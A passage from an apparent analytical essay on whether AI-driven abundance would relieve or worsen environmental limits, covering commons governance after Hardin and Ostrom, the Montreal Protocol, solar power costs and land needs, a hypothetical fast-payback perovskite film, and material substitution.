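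Their first remedy is satisficing, which means reaching a good enough level on several goals at once instead of maximizing one. They take the goals from Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with two rings. The inner ring marks the minimum people need in areas such as health and education, and the outer ring marks the planetary boundaries. Governments and AI developers would aim for the space between them.

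Resource caps would enforce the outer ring. In the pollution cap Daly described, a government fixes the total, distributes or auctions permits that add up to it, and lets the holders trade. Better technology can then increase what people get from each tonne, but it cannot raise the total. Under a cap, AI and cheap labour would be a clear benefit, because robots could repair, sort and recycle things that people now throw away. For AI itself, O'Neill and colleagues suggest limits on data centres' energy use or on computing power. Those limits would do little about the mines and factories that AI might build, so the most important caps would have to cover materials, land and pollution across the whole economy.

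They also want countries to govern AI as a global commons, a resource that belongs to everyone, through many overlapping bodies instead of one central authority. Either the leading AI companies would become collectively owned non-profits, or an international laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, would take over their work. The paper says much less about how to persuade competing companies and states to accept any of this.

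### How little a decent life requires

A cap at a safe level would be cruel if billions of people needed more than it allowed. Joel Millward-Hopkins and colleagues estimated how much energy people need in *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (2020). They listed what a decent life requires, including 15 square metres of living space per person, 50 litres of clean water a day, a phone, between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year, and a share of schools and hospitals. For each country, they multiplied each quantity by the energy needed to provide one unit of it with the most efficient technology available.

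The answer was 15.3 billion joules per person a year, a steady rate of about 490 watts. For the world population they expected in 2050, that comes to 149 exajoules, over 60% less than the world used when they wrote. These figures are for final energy, the energy delivered to users. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan extended the argument to materials in *How much growth is required to achieve good lives for all?* (2024). Using published estimates of this kind, they calculated that 8.5 billion people could have decent living standards with 30% of the energy and resources the world now uses.

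Both results describe what is technically possible. Reaching them would mean replacing most of the world's buildings, vehicles and appliances with the best designs, which cheap robots would make much easier. It would also require sharing energy more equally. In a 2022 follow-up, Millward-Hopkins found that inequality could double the energy needed to secure a decent life for everyone, because the rich use so much more than the minimum.

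If the world kept its present energy use and shared it equally, the average American would have 72% less. No country has tried redistribution on this scale. Clean electricity, which wastes less energy, would make part of that cut painless, but the rest would be a real loss. As Murphy observes in *Limits to economic growth*, growth has let governments avoid such choices because redistribution seems unnecessary when the economy is expanding. The economist Henry Wallich warned that limiting growth too soon meant "consigning billions to permanent poverty", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Looking Back on the Limits of Growth*.

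Post-growth writers answer that they want rich countries to stop pursuing growth while poor ones build the housing, clinics and power supplies they lack. Nobody would have to live at the minimum, because Hickel and Sullivan estimate that providing it for everyone would leave 70% of present resource use. Some of that could go to further comforts and research, and some could be cut to reduce environmental damage. O'Neill and colleagues propose sharing income through public services, shorter working hours, guaranteed jobs and limits on the highest incomes. They argue that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have enough.

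Meadows and colleagues also argued that continued growth would not bring equality. Growth since 1972 has lifted more than a billion people out of extreme poverty, many of them in China, which counts against their claim. The case for stopping growth is therefore much stronger for rich countries than for poor ones, and voters in rich countries are the ones who would have to accept less.

Full automation would make some redistribution unavoidable, because most people would lose their wages and need another source of income. Governments that already decided how to share output might also find it easier to limit the total. But sharing growing output is far easier than asking people to accept less, and the owners of the robots would have strong reasons to promise growth.

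## The case that shared resources are still overused

Even if robots make clean power, carbon removal and tank-grown food so cheap that nobody has to make do with less, shared resources could still be overused. On this view, lower prices help only where somebody has a reason to pay, and few people want to buy a benefit that goes almost entirely to others, as with carbon removal.

### Hardin's pasture

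*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) describes a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders use it. One more animal is worth 10 to its owner, after the cost of buying and tending it, but it destroys grazing worth 20. The ten herders share that loss equally, so the owner bears only 2 of it and gains 8 overall. The other nine lose 18 between them, so the group is 10 worse off.

Each herder is 8 better off if he adds an animal, whatever the others do. If all ten add one, each gains 10 from his own animal and loses 2 for each of the ten, so everybody ends up 10 poorer than if nobody had added any. But a herder who held back while the other nine added theirs would be 18 poorer, so all ten can understand the outcome and still add an animal.

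Hardin thought war, poaching and disease could keep the numbers of people and cattle low enough to prevent overgrazing for centuries, and that the tragedy began when life became secure. Cheap labour would have a similar effect. Suppose an animal yields 16 in milk and meat and costs 6 to buy and tend, leaving a gain of 10 before damage to the pasture. The damage is 20, of which the owner bears 2. Each further animal is less useful to him, so he stops when the next one would yield less than 8, the 6 it costs plus his 2 of the damage. If robots cut the cost from 6 to 1, he carries on until the yield falls to 3. An animal that yields 5, which was not worth keeping before, now makes its owner 2 better off and the group 16 worse off. The herders also save 5 on every animal they already had, so they may feel richer for a while, but the pasture carries more cattle and wears out sooner.

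Robots would also lower the cost of repairs. If reseeding the pasture is worth 100 to the ten herders together, it is worth 10 to each. When the price falls from 60 to 20, the group gains much more from reseeding, but a herder who paid for it alone would still lose money.

### Private goods and shared ones

Markets handle most goods better than this because a seller can refuse anyone who doesn't pay. This is true of electricity, metals and food, and nobody else can have what one buyer uses up, so economists call them private goods. As these goods get cheaper, firms supply more of them without any agreement among the users.

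*Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) defines a common-pool resource as one from which it is especially costly to exclude people, and in which each person's use leaves less for the rest. These two features make it harder to manage than other resources. Fish stocks fit the definition, and so does the atmosphere when people use it to dispose of waste. Economists call a stable climate a public good instead, because one country's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's.

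| | Can a supplier refuse those who don't pay? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, metals, food | Yes | Yes |
| Fish on the high seas; the air as a dump for carbon dioxide | Hardly | Yes |
| A stable climate; the survival of wild species | No | No |

Wild habitat is partly a private good and partly a public one. A forest's owner may be able to fence it and can sell timber or soya from the land, but cannot charge the world for the continued existence of a beetle species.

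Ostrom and colleagues distinguish between taking too much of a shared resource and contributing too little to its upkeep, both of which are forms of free-riding. Countries take too much when they burn coal, and contribute too little when they leave carbon removal to others. Cheap energy can help reduce coal burning by giving buyers a better alternative. Households save on their bills when they install solar panels, but they get almost nothing back if they pay to bury a tonne of carbon dioxide.

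Private goods can protect a commons without anyone intending it, if the harmless product is also cheaper. If protein grown in tanks cost less than beef, ranchers would have fewer customers and would clear less forest. But producing private goods can also damage a commons, since a company that mines cheap copper may leave the waste in a river that nobody owns.

### Commons that people manage well

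Hardin thought the only ways to prevent overuse were to put the resource under state control or divide it into private property. Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career showing that there were other ways.

Herders in Mongolia kept their tradition of holding land in common as groups and moving their animals between seasonal grazing grounds. Russia and China settled their herders on state collectives, and China later divided the land among households. By the late 1990s, about three-quarters of the Russian pasture in the region and over a third of the Chinese pasture were degraded, compared with a tenth in Mongolia. The three countries differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that group ownership works better. It does show that shared pasture can stay in better condition than pasture managed under Hardin's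 two remedies, state control and private division.

Ostrom also tested Hardin's logic in the laboratory, in experiments described in her Nobel lecture (Ostrom, in *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*). Eight people each divided tokens between a private account with a fixed return and a shared one whose return depended on how much everyone put in. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the shared account. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would together put in 64, and players who could not talk put in even more. When players could talk face to face, they often agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nothing enforced their promises. Groups that chose their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible maximum even after the fines.

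Rules imposed from outside worked less well than discussion in a similar game that researchers ran in Colombia with villagers who used local forests. People in five villages could discuss how much to harvest. In five others, the researchers announced a legal limit and a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round. The villagers given the limit took more from the imaginary forest than those who had only talked.

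Ostrom looked for particular rules that separated successful commons from failed ones, but the rules varied too much from place to place. She found broader regularities instead:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions, and those who gain more pay more.
- Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- The users, or people answerable to them, watch both the resource and each other.
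- Penalties start very low and rise for repeat offenders.
- Quarrels can go to a quick and cheap local forum.
- The government accepts the users' right to make rules.
- Larger systems have several layers of organisation, each nested in the next.

A later review covered more than 100 studies that tested these principles. Two-thirds of the studies found that lasting arrangements had most of the features and failed ones did not. That is decent support, though the list is more useful for describing arrangements that tend to last than for designing new ones. People also did not always organise. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers that Ostrom's colleagues examined, 11 had no rules of any kind.

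Evidence from Nepal most directly challenges the hope that better machines will solve the problem. Farmers there built irrigation channels from mud, stone and trees, and the government replaced some of them with concrete and steel. Ostrom's group compared 97 farmer-run systems with 21 government ones. At the far end of the channels, where water is scarcest, farmers grew the equivalent of 2.4 full crops a year in the farmer-run systems and 1.8 in the government ones. Systems with modern headworks delivered less water to the far end even after statistical adjustment for size, slope and other differences. One government project replaced five farmers' systems and never reliably supplied more than two of the villages.

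The economist Roy Gardner, working with Ostrom, suggested that the yearly repairs a mud dam needs give farmers near the source a reason to share water. They depend on the labour of farmers at the far end, so they have to let enough water through to keep those farmers willing to help. A permanent dam ends that dependence, and robot repair crews would too. The farmers upstream could then keep the water.

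### The atmosphere and the high seas

Few of Ostrom's conditions hold for the largest commons, and the hardest to meet is limiting who can use the resource. A village can decide who may graze its pasture, but every country emits carbon dioxide into the same air, and no one can exclude any of them. The high seas begin 200 nautical miles from the coast, and any state may send ships there. Regional bodies set catch limits for their members, but an owner can register a boat in a non-member country to avoid them.

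Monitoring is much better, and AI can improve it further. Satellites can already detect large methane leaks and find fishing boats that have switched off their tracking transmitters. But as Ostrom and colleagues warned, people still have to decide what to do with better information.

There are hardly any penalties for overusing shared resources. Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, and the United States has left the agreement twice. On the high seas, generally only the country whose flag a ship flies can punish its crew. A UN treaty that took effect in January 2026 lets its members create protected areas there, but it binds only those members.

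Treaties only partly meet Ostrom's condition that users should have a say in the rules. States make the rules themselves, but those with most to lose, including people not yet born, have little or no say. In a village, a majority can usually bind the rest, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that agree to it, so a reluctant government can demand special treatment in return for joining. The benefits and harms are also mismatched, since the countries that have burned the most fuel are seldom the ones that suffer most from the heat.

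Scholars disagree about how much this matters. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that the underlying logic is the same for a village and for the world, so what encourages cooperation in one should encourage it in the other. *Design Principles for Global Commons*, which also considers the risks of new technologies, finds that most of Ostrom's principles carry over but the list needs changes. The number of users may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because a few large economies produce most emissions and their governments talk constantly. These governments are more like players who can talk to one another than Hardin's isolated herders, but they lack a way to punish a member that breaks its word.

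AI-enabled abundance could leave people less time to adapt their rules for sharing resources. Villagers often spent generations adjusting such rules by trial and error, and in 1999 Ostrom and colleagues thought faster change was already making this learning harder. In an economy that doubled every two or three years, a fishing fleet could double between one round of negotiations and the next. Abundance could also weaken the incentive to protect a resource, since Ostrom and colleagues noted that people manage a resource better when they expect its price to rise. If farmed or tank-grown fish made wild fish nearly worthless, fishers would have less reason to catch them, but also less reason to attend meetings about protecting them.

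### Rivals who can't afford to hold back

A state that lets its rivals outgrow it may lose the means to defend itself, whereas a herder who keeps fewer cattle only ends up poorer than his neighbours. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of two equal countries with automated economies, one of which reinvests everything it produces while the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. Companies that compete for customers and individuals who compete for position face the same pressure not to fall behind.

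Even if the United States and China both gave up the robots, Binder argues, they would still have to stop every other country from importing or developing them, and the reward for doing so would never go away. "Someone would say yes," he writes. On this account, restraint in growth is itself a public good, because every country would share in the cleaner air and the quieter world, while each one that held back would bear the burden of its restraint alone.

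The argument is strong against plans to stop growth, but weaker against modest environmental spending. Under the assumptions of the two-country example, if a country diverted 2% of its output to repairing the environment, its economy would be only about 3% smaller than its rival's after two years and 15% smaller after ten. Many governments could accept the smaller gap, and an agreement that made the rival spend too would narrow it. Giving up fossil fuels would be a much greater sacrifice as long as they allow much faster growth than solar power.

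In an October 2026 essay in Jacobin, Noah Gordon applies a similar argument to the AI industry. He grants that AI may bring astonishing breakthroughs well before mid-century, but complains that the people building it have given little thought to how technology and politics interact under capitalism, where even a well-meaning company may be afraid to slow down because of its competitors. He sees their optimism as a return to the early economics of climate change, when William Nordhaus's models gave little weight to distant damage because later generations would be rich enough to bear it. By 2013 Nordhaus was simply assuming a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. Gordon adds that newer climate models project a thousandfold growth in carbon removal within two or three decades, although it is a public good and earns nobody any money.

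Carbon removal earns nothing while governments leave it unpaid, but a subsidy, or a law that made polluters buy it, would create an income. Passing such a law is the kind of political change that Gordon fears will come too late. His fear is reasonable, because cheaper technology makes the law more likely only by making it less expensive to obey. His own remedy, public control of AI, would let a government direct the technology towards work that no customer pays for. But a state that owned its AI companies would still have rivals, and public ownership can also ruin a commons, as it did with the Russian pastures.

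### How the world saved the ozone layer

Countries have solved one global problem of this kind. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, safe gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs. They later tightened it to a full ban, and every country in the United Nations has now joined. Output of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%, and scientists expect the layer to recover over most of the world by around 2040 and over Antarctica by the 2060s.

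Neither the substitutes nor the treaty would have achieved this alone. DuPont, the largest producer, had shelved its research on replacements around 1980 because they would cost more than CFCs and no law required them. Once a ban looked likely, it said that it could have them ready in about five years. The treaty gave chemical companies a market for the substitutes, and as the substitutes improved, governments found it easier to agree to a stricter treaty. (Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut those as well.)

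The Montreal Protocol also had much of what the Paris agreement lacks. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that stayed out lost its suppliers and customers. Rich countries paid the extra costs of poorer ones, which also had more time to comply. Monitoring worked. In 2018 American scientists found that emissions of one banned gas were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions there fell after a crackdown.

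Climate change is harder to address than ozone depletion was, mainly because the industries involved are larger. CFCs were made by a small number of companies, which could also make and sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and a country that lives by exporting oil cannot switch to selling the sunlight that would replace it. The danger from a thinner ozone layer was also easier to grasp, since it meant more skin cancer within voters' lifetimes. And the American government calculated that cutting CFCs would pay for itself even if other countries did nothing.

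AI could shrink part of this difference. If it made clean power cheaper than coal everywhere, most countries would lose little by promising to give up coal, and those that kept the promise would have less to fear from those that cheated. But cheaper clean power would not by itself remove the carbon dioxide already in the air. Much of that will stay for centuries unless somebody pays to take it out, whereas CFCs break down over decades once people stop releasing them.

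## Can solar power meet present demand cheaply?

Before clean power can undercut coal everywhere, there has to be room to produce enough of it. A good site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night through the year. A panel with an efficiency of 25% turns that into 50 watts of electricity, and losses from dust, heat and wiring take a fifth, which leaves 40. Binder puts present energy use at 18 terawatts, slightly below the round figure of 20. Supplying it would take

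18 × 10¹² W ÷ 40 W/m² = 4.5 × 10¹¹ m²

or 450,000 square kilometres of panel, an area the size of Sweden and 0.3% of the world's land.

Ordinary panels already perform about this well. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a yearly survey from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the efficiency of new panels at about 24%, so a square metre can produce about 240 watts in full sun. The average large solar farm completed in 2025 produces 16.5% of its maximum output over the year, which again works out to about 40 watts per square metre of panel.

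A solar farm takes up more land than its panels do, because the rows must be spaced apart so they don't shade each other. Panels typically cover between a third and a half of the site. With that spacing, 18 terawatts would need 0.9 to 1.35 million square kilometres, which is less than 1% of the world's land and under 3% of the area used for farming.

An electrified economy would need less energy than today's, because two-thirds of the current supply is lost as waste heat and people use only the equivalent of six or seven terawatts. Electric machines and storage also lose some energy, so 10 terawatts is a reasonable guess for providing the same heat, light and transport. That would take about 250,000 square kilometres of solar panels, on sites covering 500,000 to 750,000 square kilometres.

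Crowded and cloudy countries have less room to spare. By the same reasoning, Germany would need 3–4% of its land. Some of the panels can go on roofs and reservoirs. Power from floating solar farms completed in 2025 cost about a fifth more than the average for solar farms on land.

### What solar power costs by day and by night

Solar panels supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and less than 2% of its energy. IRENA counts 511 gigawatts of new solar capacity that year, while TaiyangNews' *Ember* reports that Ember counts 647. IRENA's figure is lower largely because it measures the power that leaves a solar farm after conversion to alternating current, whereas other counts usually add up the panels' ratings.

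The world would need solar panels rated at about 60 terawatts to generate an average of 10 terawatts. If they last 30 years, building and then replacing them would take two terawatts of new panels a year, roughly three times what was installed in 2025. At the 2025 average of $667 per kilowatt, 60 terawatts would cost $40 trillion. Spread over 30 years, that is a little over 1% of today's world economic output each year, excluding batteries and power lines. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) shows solar output doubling about every three years. Five more doublings would bring it to 10 terawatts around 2040, though industries seldom sustain such growth as they get larger.

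Power from the average new solar farm cost $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025 (an American home uses roughly a megawatt-hour a month). That was 89% less than in 2010 but no less than in 2024. It cost about $35 in India and China and $65 in Germany. More than nine in ten large renewable projects produced power for less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market.

Storage prices are falling faster. A large four-hour battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of capacity in 2025, nearly 30% less than the year before. In China it cost under $70. Ember estimates that the world installed enough batteries in 2025 to move 14% of the year's new solar output from midday to other hours. In Chile and Australia the share was over half.

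Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), in *24/7 renewables*, modelled solar farms with enough extra panels and batteries to meet 95% of a constant, day-and-night demand over a year. At good sites in Brazil, India, Australia and South Africa, the power cost $65–82 per megawatt-hour, about twice as much as solar power delivered only when the sun shone. Power from new coal plants in China cost $70–85 per megawatt-hour. Al Dhafra in Abu Dhabi, a project of this kind, will combine 5.2 gigawatts of panels with batteries that can run for 19 hours. It is meant to supply a steady gigawatt for around $70 per megawatt-hour.

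The missing 5% is 18 days' supply a year, and it gets expensive to fill. At the cheapest Chinese site in the study, power cost $34 at 95% reliability and $46 at 99%. The model also used only one year's weather, so it could miss the worst dark spells. But a grid that connects many places can share their power, and few customers need a constant supply. The results are strong evidence that solar power can meet most of the demand in sunny countries, where most people live, at prices they already pay.

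### Northern winters and fuels

In December, a German solar farm produces about a quarter of its average monthly output. A country that relied on solar power alone would therefore need about four times as many panels, which would raise the price from $65 to around $260 per megawatt-hour, excluding batteries.

Storing summer power for winter would cost even more. IRENA's cost survey gives a projected 2030 cost of $26–38 per kilowatt-hour for batteries that discharge over 100 hours. Storing three months' supply for a steady demand of one kilowatt would take about 2,200 kilowatt-hours of these batteries and cost about $66,000, ten times as much as the German panels needed to produce the power. A seasonal battery is used only once a year, so its cost can't be spread over thousands of uses like that of a battery that runs every night.

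Northern countries therefore also need other sources. Wind is stronger in winter, and Dardour and colleagues estimate that wind with batteries costs around $90 per megawatt-hour in Germany. They cite an Ember analysis that found days with little wind and little sun make up only 2% of the year in Britain. But such days can come in a row, so a northern grid also needs long power lines, hydroelectric dams, nuclear or geothermal plants, or stored fuel.

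That fuel could be hydrogen, which an electrolyser makes by splitting water with electricity. Hydrogen could also serve several industries that can't easily run on electricity alone. It can turn iron ore into iron, go into nitrogen fertiliser, and combine with carbon dioxide to make fuel for ships and long-distance aircraft. Electricity accounts for two-thirds or more of the cost of hydrogen made this way, so cheap solar power would make it much cheaper. But making synthetic jet fuel loses more than half the electricity, and a solar-powered factory stands idle at night unless it has batteries. Cement emissions are harder still to eliminate, because heating limestone releases carbon dioxide whatever provides the heat.

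Sunny countries could make these fuels and ship them north. Robots would make the factories cheaper, and the main remaining cost would be the extra solar farms needed to make up for the lost energy.

### Which costs AI and robots could cut

Solar power became cheap largely through practice. A learning curve describes how the cost of a product falls each time its total production doubles:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *r*)ⁿ

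where *r* is the learning rate. For solar farms, Dardour and colleagues estimate a rate of about 34%, so one doubling would cut the present $667 per kilowatt to $440, and two would cut it to $290. If capacity went on doubling every three years, the curve would reach about $170 by 2035. They forecast $351 instead, because they expect labour, permits and grid connections to hold costs up. The recent fall in panel prices was also partly a glut. Chinese companies had built too many factories and sold panels at or below cost, and prices rose again in early 2026.

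Panels, and the inverters that convert their output to alternating current, now make up only about 35% of the cost of a solar farm. Frames, cables and other hardware account for 27%, installation for 18%, and design, permits, finance and profit for another 18%. Robots have begun to do some of the installation. At the Culcairn solar farm in Australia, they installed 10,000 panels in under ten weeks and cut installation costs by 30%. That saving would lower the total cost of an average farm by only about 5%. Eliminating the last two categories of cost entirely would lower it by about a third. Much larger reductions would also require machines to replace people in mines, smelters and glassworks.

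Much of the cost of building a solar farm in the United States is avoidable. It costs $1,180 per kilowatt there, against $533 in China, because tariffs, slow permits and scarce grid connections push up the American price. AI could design the farm, survey the wildlife, fill in the applications and help engineers check whether the local grid can take the power. But a new connection may require a power line across other people's land, and many American counties have restricted large solar farms because residents don't want to live beside them. Cheap AI labour doesn't resolve those objections, and opponents can also use AI to write them quickly.

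A solar farm with batteries takes only a year or two to build once it has its permits and grid connection, so waiting for decisions accounts for much of the delay. Governments can speed up these decisions. After the oil crisis of early 2026, the Philippines fast-tracked grid connections for nearly 1,500 megawatts of renewable projects.

Financing is a small share of the cost of building a solar farm, but it has a large effect on the cost of the farm's electricity, because the owner pays almost everything at the start and earns it back over decades. If an average farm has to repay its cost over 25 years, the repayments come to $27 per megawatt-hour at a real interest rate of 3%, typical of the United States and Australia, and $51 at 10%, as in the riskiest countries. In IRENA's model, national conditions such as inflation and the risk that a government defaults account for 56% of the variation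 in financing costs. AI might help lenders judge a project, but it can't ensure that a government meets its obligations.

An industrial explosion would push interest rates up. An economy that doubled every 17 months, the fastest pace Binder finds with present-day panels, would grow by over 60% a year. Investors could earn about that much by building robot factories, so they would expect the same return from solar farms. At 60% interest, repayments on the same farm would be nearly $280 per megawatt-hour. Panels would have to become ten times cheaper to bring the price back to what it is at 3% interest. The optimists' argument is therefore stronger with cheap robots and moderate growth than with the fastest growth, unless somebody finds a much cheaper way to capture sunlight.

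### A film that repays its energy in days

In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder describes a way to shorten solar power's energy payback time, the time an energy system takes to produce the energy used to build it. An economy that runs on solar power can't grow faster than it can expand its solar equipment. If the payback time is *T*, the growth rate is at most 1/*T*, even if everything else is free. Today's panels have a payback time of about a year, mostly because of the glass, metal and thick layers that protect them outdoors for decades.

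The film would last one year. It consists of two layers of perovskite between plastic sheets. Perovskites are a family of crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would roll the film out over the ground, like the plastic sheeting farmers use against weeds, and pin it down with steel staples. A square metre would weigh 100 grams and take about 4.1 million joules to make. Producing 40 watts, it would return that energy in 28 hours.

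Cables, converters and storage add much more to the energy needed for construction. Binder's batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste 45% of the electricity, compared with 10–15% for lithium batteries, but take far less energy to build because iron ore is so cheap. For a system with storage that sends its power 1,000 kilometres, the energy payback time is 10.4 days. Nearly two-thirds of the energy used to build the system goes into the electrical equipment, mainly pylons and aluminium cable.

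The factories need energy too, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has had to repay its own. Binder adds up 36 manufacturing steps and finds that the growth rate per day, *g*, satisfies

10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1

The first term is the energy in the solar equipment and the second is the energy in the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 a day, so the system could double in 13 days, or 16 after allowing for the time it takes to build the plants. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, doubling would take 32 days.

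These limits apply only to the energy system. Even if energy were free, Binder's whole economy would take more than five months to double, because machine tools and steelworks would limit its growth. Robots and computer chips might limit it more.

Nobody has built the film. Binder designed it with help from Anthropic's AI model Claude, which also estimated the size of the factories. Double-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but the new battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. But even if the payback estimate were five times too low, the system would repay its energy in under two months instead of a year.

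Solar film could remove the main advantage of fossil fuels in a race between states. It would take roughly as long to replace its equipment as today's power sector (about a month on the present energy mix) or oil and gas extraction (about 40 days). A country that wanted to grow quickly would then have no strong reason to prefer gas, although engineers could also redesign gas plants for speed. Any advantage from the film would come too late to prevent pollution from the fossil-fuelled plants used to build the first film factories.

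### Equipment that multiplies and equipment that lasts

Covering 450,000 square kilometres with film that lasts a year would produce 45 million tonnes of waste annually. About 30 million tonnes of that would be plastic, more than twice what the world's farms now use. Ordinary glass panels covering the same area would produce roughly four times as much waste by weight each year, because they weigh around 100 times as much as the film and last only about 25 times as long.

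| | Ordinary silicon panel | One-year film |
|---|---|---|
| Weight per square metre | About 11 kg | 0.1 kg |
| Working life | 25 years | 1 year |
| Waste a year from 450,000 km² | About 200 million tonnes | 45 million tonnes |
| Main materials | Glass, aluminium, silicon | Plastic, with some lead |

The contents of the waste matter more than its weight. Recyclers can easily recover a panel's aluminium frame and crush the glass for reuse. But the film is a stack of very thin layers stuck together, and its perovskite contains lead in a form that dissolves in water. The full system, including the extra film needed to make up for storage and transmission losses, would hold about 1.1 million tonnes of lead. Wind and hail would tear some of the film, and rain could carry the lead into the soil. Synthetic chemicals and plastics have already crossed their planetary boundary, and the waste film would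 add to both every year.

Film also covers the ground completely, whereas conventional solar farms leave room for grass and grazing sheep between the rows of panels. Film would need less land but would leave almost nothing alive on it. Robots could collect the old film and recover the lead, but the owner would save money by leaving the scraps in the field unless a law or a deposit scheme made recovery worthwhile.

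The one-year life is a bigger drawback for the rest of the system. Pylons and cables can't be made as thin as film, because they have to carry heavy loads and large currents. Replacing them every year would be a huge waste of metal in an economy that had stopped growing, while in a fast-growing one it might make financial sense. Suppose a cheap machine costs 1 and lasts a year, and a sturdy one costs 4 and lasts 25 years. If investors can earn a rate *g* elsewhere, a machine that costs *C* and lasts *L* years has a yearly cost of

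*Cg* / (1 − e^(−*gL*))

At a rate of 3%, the cheap machine costs 1.02 a year and the sturdy one 0.23. At 48%, the continuous rate equivalent to doubling in 17 months, the cheap one costs 1.26 and the sturdy one 1.92, so the sturdy one no longer saves money.

Meeting present demand doesn't require such growth for long. Solar output has to double about six times to reach 18 terawatts, which would take three months at 16 days per doubling and six years at one doubling a year. If the goal were only to supply present demand, it would be better to build sturdy equipment from the start and accept the slower pace. Owners could also use the film for a few years and then replace it with something that lasts, provided they were willing to stop expanding.

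### Growth fuelled by sunlight

Economic theory gives some reason to doubt that they would stop. In *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 conference, Lemoine (2025) adds energy to a standard growth model and asks what each source allows if technology never improves. Wood grows on a fixed area of land, so output per person falls as the population rises. Coal lets output keep up with population. Solar panels differ because they supply power for years without further work, and factories can use that power to make more panels.

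Solar energy can drive lasting growth in the model in two ways. In the first, energy can easily replace the workers and machinery used to make panels. Energy per person then grows at the rate

*r* − (*ρ* + *λ*)

where *r* is the energy that panels yield each year per unit of energy spent on making them, *ρ* measures how much people prefer income now to income later, and *λ* is the share of panels that wears out each year. When panel-making needs nothing but energy, *r* is the inverse of the payback time, so shortening the payback speeds up growth directly. In the second, robots make both the panels and more robots. Growth is then possible even if energy is a poorer substitute for other inputs, provided that panels and robots are productive enough.

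The model can also produce a decline. If energy is essential to making panels and each panel yields too little, the economy can't spare enough energy to maintain its supply. Some energy analysts fear this "net energy cliff". Lemoine cites two studies in which a full renewable system returns only about five times the energy put into it, while estimates of what a society needs range from 1.1 to 15 times. A panel that generates as much energy in a year as it took to make, and lasts 25 years, returns about 25 times that energy, before counting storage and power lines. Present-day solar power therefore seems unlikely to cause a decline, and robots would make one even less likely.

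Growth in the model is much slower than in Binder's. In a simulation without robots, the number of panels grows explosively, but output per person rises by only 0.2–0.3% a year because making final goods still takes human labour. Even in the version with robots, the robots build only panels and other robots. Binder's robots do every job, so more energy and machines directly produce more goods. The difference depends on how much work AI can take over, which neither model predicts. The paper's analysis of climate policy was unfinished in the December 2025 draft.

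Lemoine treats sunny land as plentiful, which is reasonable at first. But if the solar film needed to meet present demand covered 0.3% of the world's land, it would have to cover about three-quarters of that land after demand had doubled eight times.

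## Does cheap energy make minerals plentiful?

Panels, cables and robots all need metal, and the classic argument that cheap energy would keep metal plentiful is half a century old. Goeller and Weinberg (1976), in *The Age of Substitutability*, proposed a principle of "infinite" substitutability. H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg had both worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre of nuclear research. They held that a society with enough energy could live on practically inexhaustible materials, chiefly glass, plastic, wood, cement, iron, aluminium and magnesium, and lose little of its standard of living. They made exceptions for fossil fuels, phosphorus and a few trace elements that crops need. Otherwise "energy is the ultimate raw material", a line that the economist Julian Simon quotes with approval in *Why Are Material-Technical Resource Forecasts So Often Wrong?*

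Aluminium, for example, can replace copper in power lines and motors. Binder notes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper for the same cross-section but has only a third of the density. An aluminium cable that carries the same current is therefore thicker but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy, which matters in a drone but hardly in a factory. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity. If aluminium replaced all 23 million tonnes of copper that mines produce in a year, smelting it would take about 170 terawatt-hours, or half a percent of the world's electricity. Aluminium makes up 8% of the Earth's crust, so a shortage of copper would mostly mean bulkier machines and somewhat higher electricity use.

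Cheap energy also weakens one of the exceptions, the need for carbon and hydrogen to make plastics. With enough electricity, a factory can combine carbon dioxide with hydrogen from water to make hydrocarbons, as it would for synthetic jet fuel. *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* (Ayres, 2005) was too pessimistic in arguing that only photosynthesis could make hydrocarbons from carbon dioxide.

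The principle is weaker for metals used in small quantities for specialised purposes. Magnets that must stay strong when hot need dysprosium, and the common ferrite substitute stores about a tenth as much magnetic energy. A year's world output of iridium would equip only about 20 gigawatts of one type of electrolyser. Another type needs no iridium, so the hydrogen industry could manage, but engineers can't count on always finding such an easy alternative.

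### Reserves, prices and a bet

People who forecast that a metal will run out usually divide its reserves by yearly use. Reserves are the ore that companies can mine profitably today, while resources also include known or likely deposits that they can't yet mine at a profit. The US Geological Survey, which publishes the standard figures, puts copper reserves at 980 million tonnes, or 43 years' worth at the 2025 rate of mining (USGS, 2026).

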